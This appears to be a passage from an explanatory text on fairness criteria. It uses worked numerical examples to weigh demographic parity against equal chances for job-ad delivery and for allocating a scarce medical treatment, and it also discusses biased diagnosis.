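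Men and women who could do or train for a job plausibly have an equal claim to see an advertisement for it. Seeing an advertisement requires no merit, and people who aren't interested can ignore it, so showing it to more women is unlikely to harm them. Past clicks are also a poor guide to who should see it, even if a system can predict clicks perfectly, because they may reflect the belief that such careers are for men. Nobody knows how the people who never saw the advertisement would have responded. Foulds and Pan found that a career-advice system trained on social media data also followed stereotypes, recommending computer science and executive jobs more to boys, and nursing and homemaking more to girls. A parity intervention reduced the stereotyping.

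Parity still reduces the number of views an advertiser can buy when ads cost more to show to one group. Suppose an advertiser has $1,200, equal numbers of men and women use the site, and 1,000 views cost $10 for men and $20 for women. Spending half the money on each sex buys 60,000 views by men and 30,000 by women, which gives ratios of 1.33 and 0.67. Parity buys 40,000 of each, or 10,000 fewer views overall. That loss is modest if the aim is to give people equal access to the advertised opportunity.

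An advertiser required to show a job advertisement to men and women at equal rates could still select carelessly. It could choose men who are looking for work but choose women at random, then cite the women's low response as a reason to stop showing them the advertisement. Comparing the selection rates of men and women who are looking for work would reveal the difference in treatment.

### Allocating a scarce treatment

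The premise of equal claims to a scarce medical treatment holds only among people who are equally ill. Suppose a hospital has 100 courses of a treatment and serves 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 150 people need the treatment, compared with 50 in group B.

| | Treated in group A | Treated in group B | Ratios to the overall rate | Share of ill people treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
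| Parity in the whole population | 50 | 50 | 1 and 1 | 33% and 100% |
| Equal chances for ill people | 75 | 25 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% |

Equal treatment rates across the whole population leave two thirds of the ill people in group A untreated, while everyone in group B who needs treatment gets it. If group A is ill more often because of past injustice, the premise about unjust causes is true, but it supports giving the group more treatment. The argument from missing outcomes is also weak here, because the relevant outcome is illness, which doctors can often observe before they decide.

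Biased measurement can still matter. If doctors fail to diagnose 50 of the 150 ill people in group A, the hospital sees 100 patients from group A and 50 from group B. Giving each patient the same two-in-three chance of treatment produces a ratio of one among diagnosed patients, but treats 44% of the ill people in group A and 67% in group B. Better diagnosis, or an allocation that allows for the missed cases, would address this, but equal rates in the whole population would make group A's position worse.

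Giving ill people equal chances of treatment can also conflict with saving as many as possible, as in the flood. If the treatment cures 80% of patients in group A and 40% in group B, giving every course to group A cures 80 people, while giving equal chances cures 70. People who think that the ill have equal claims to treatment will accept losing some cures, but how many is a moral choice that can't be derived from the ratio.
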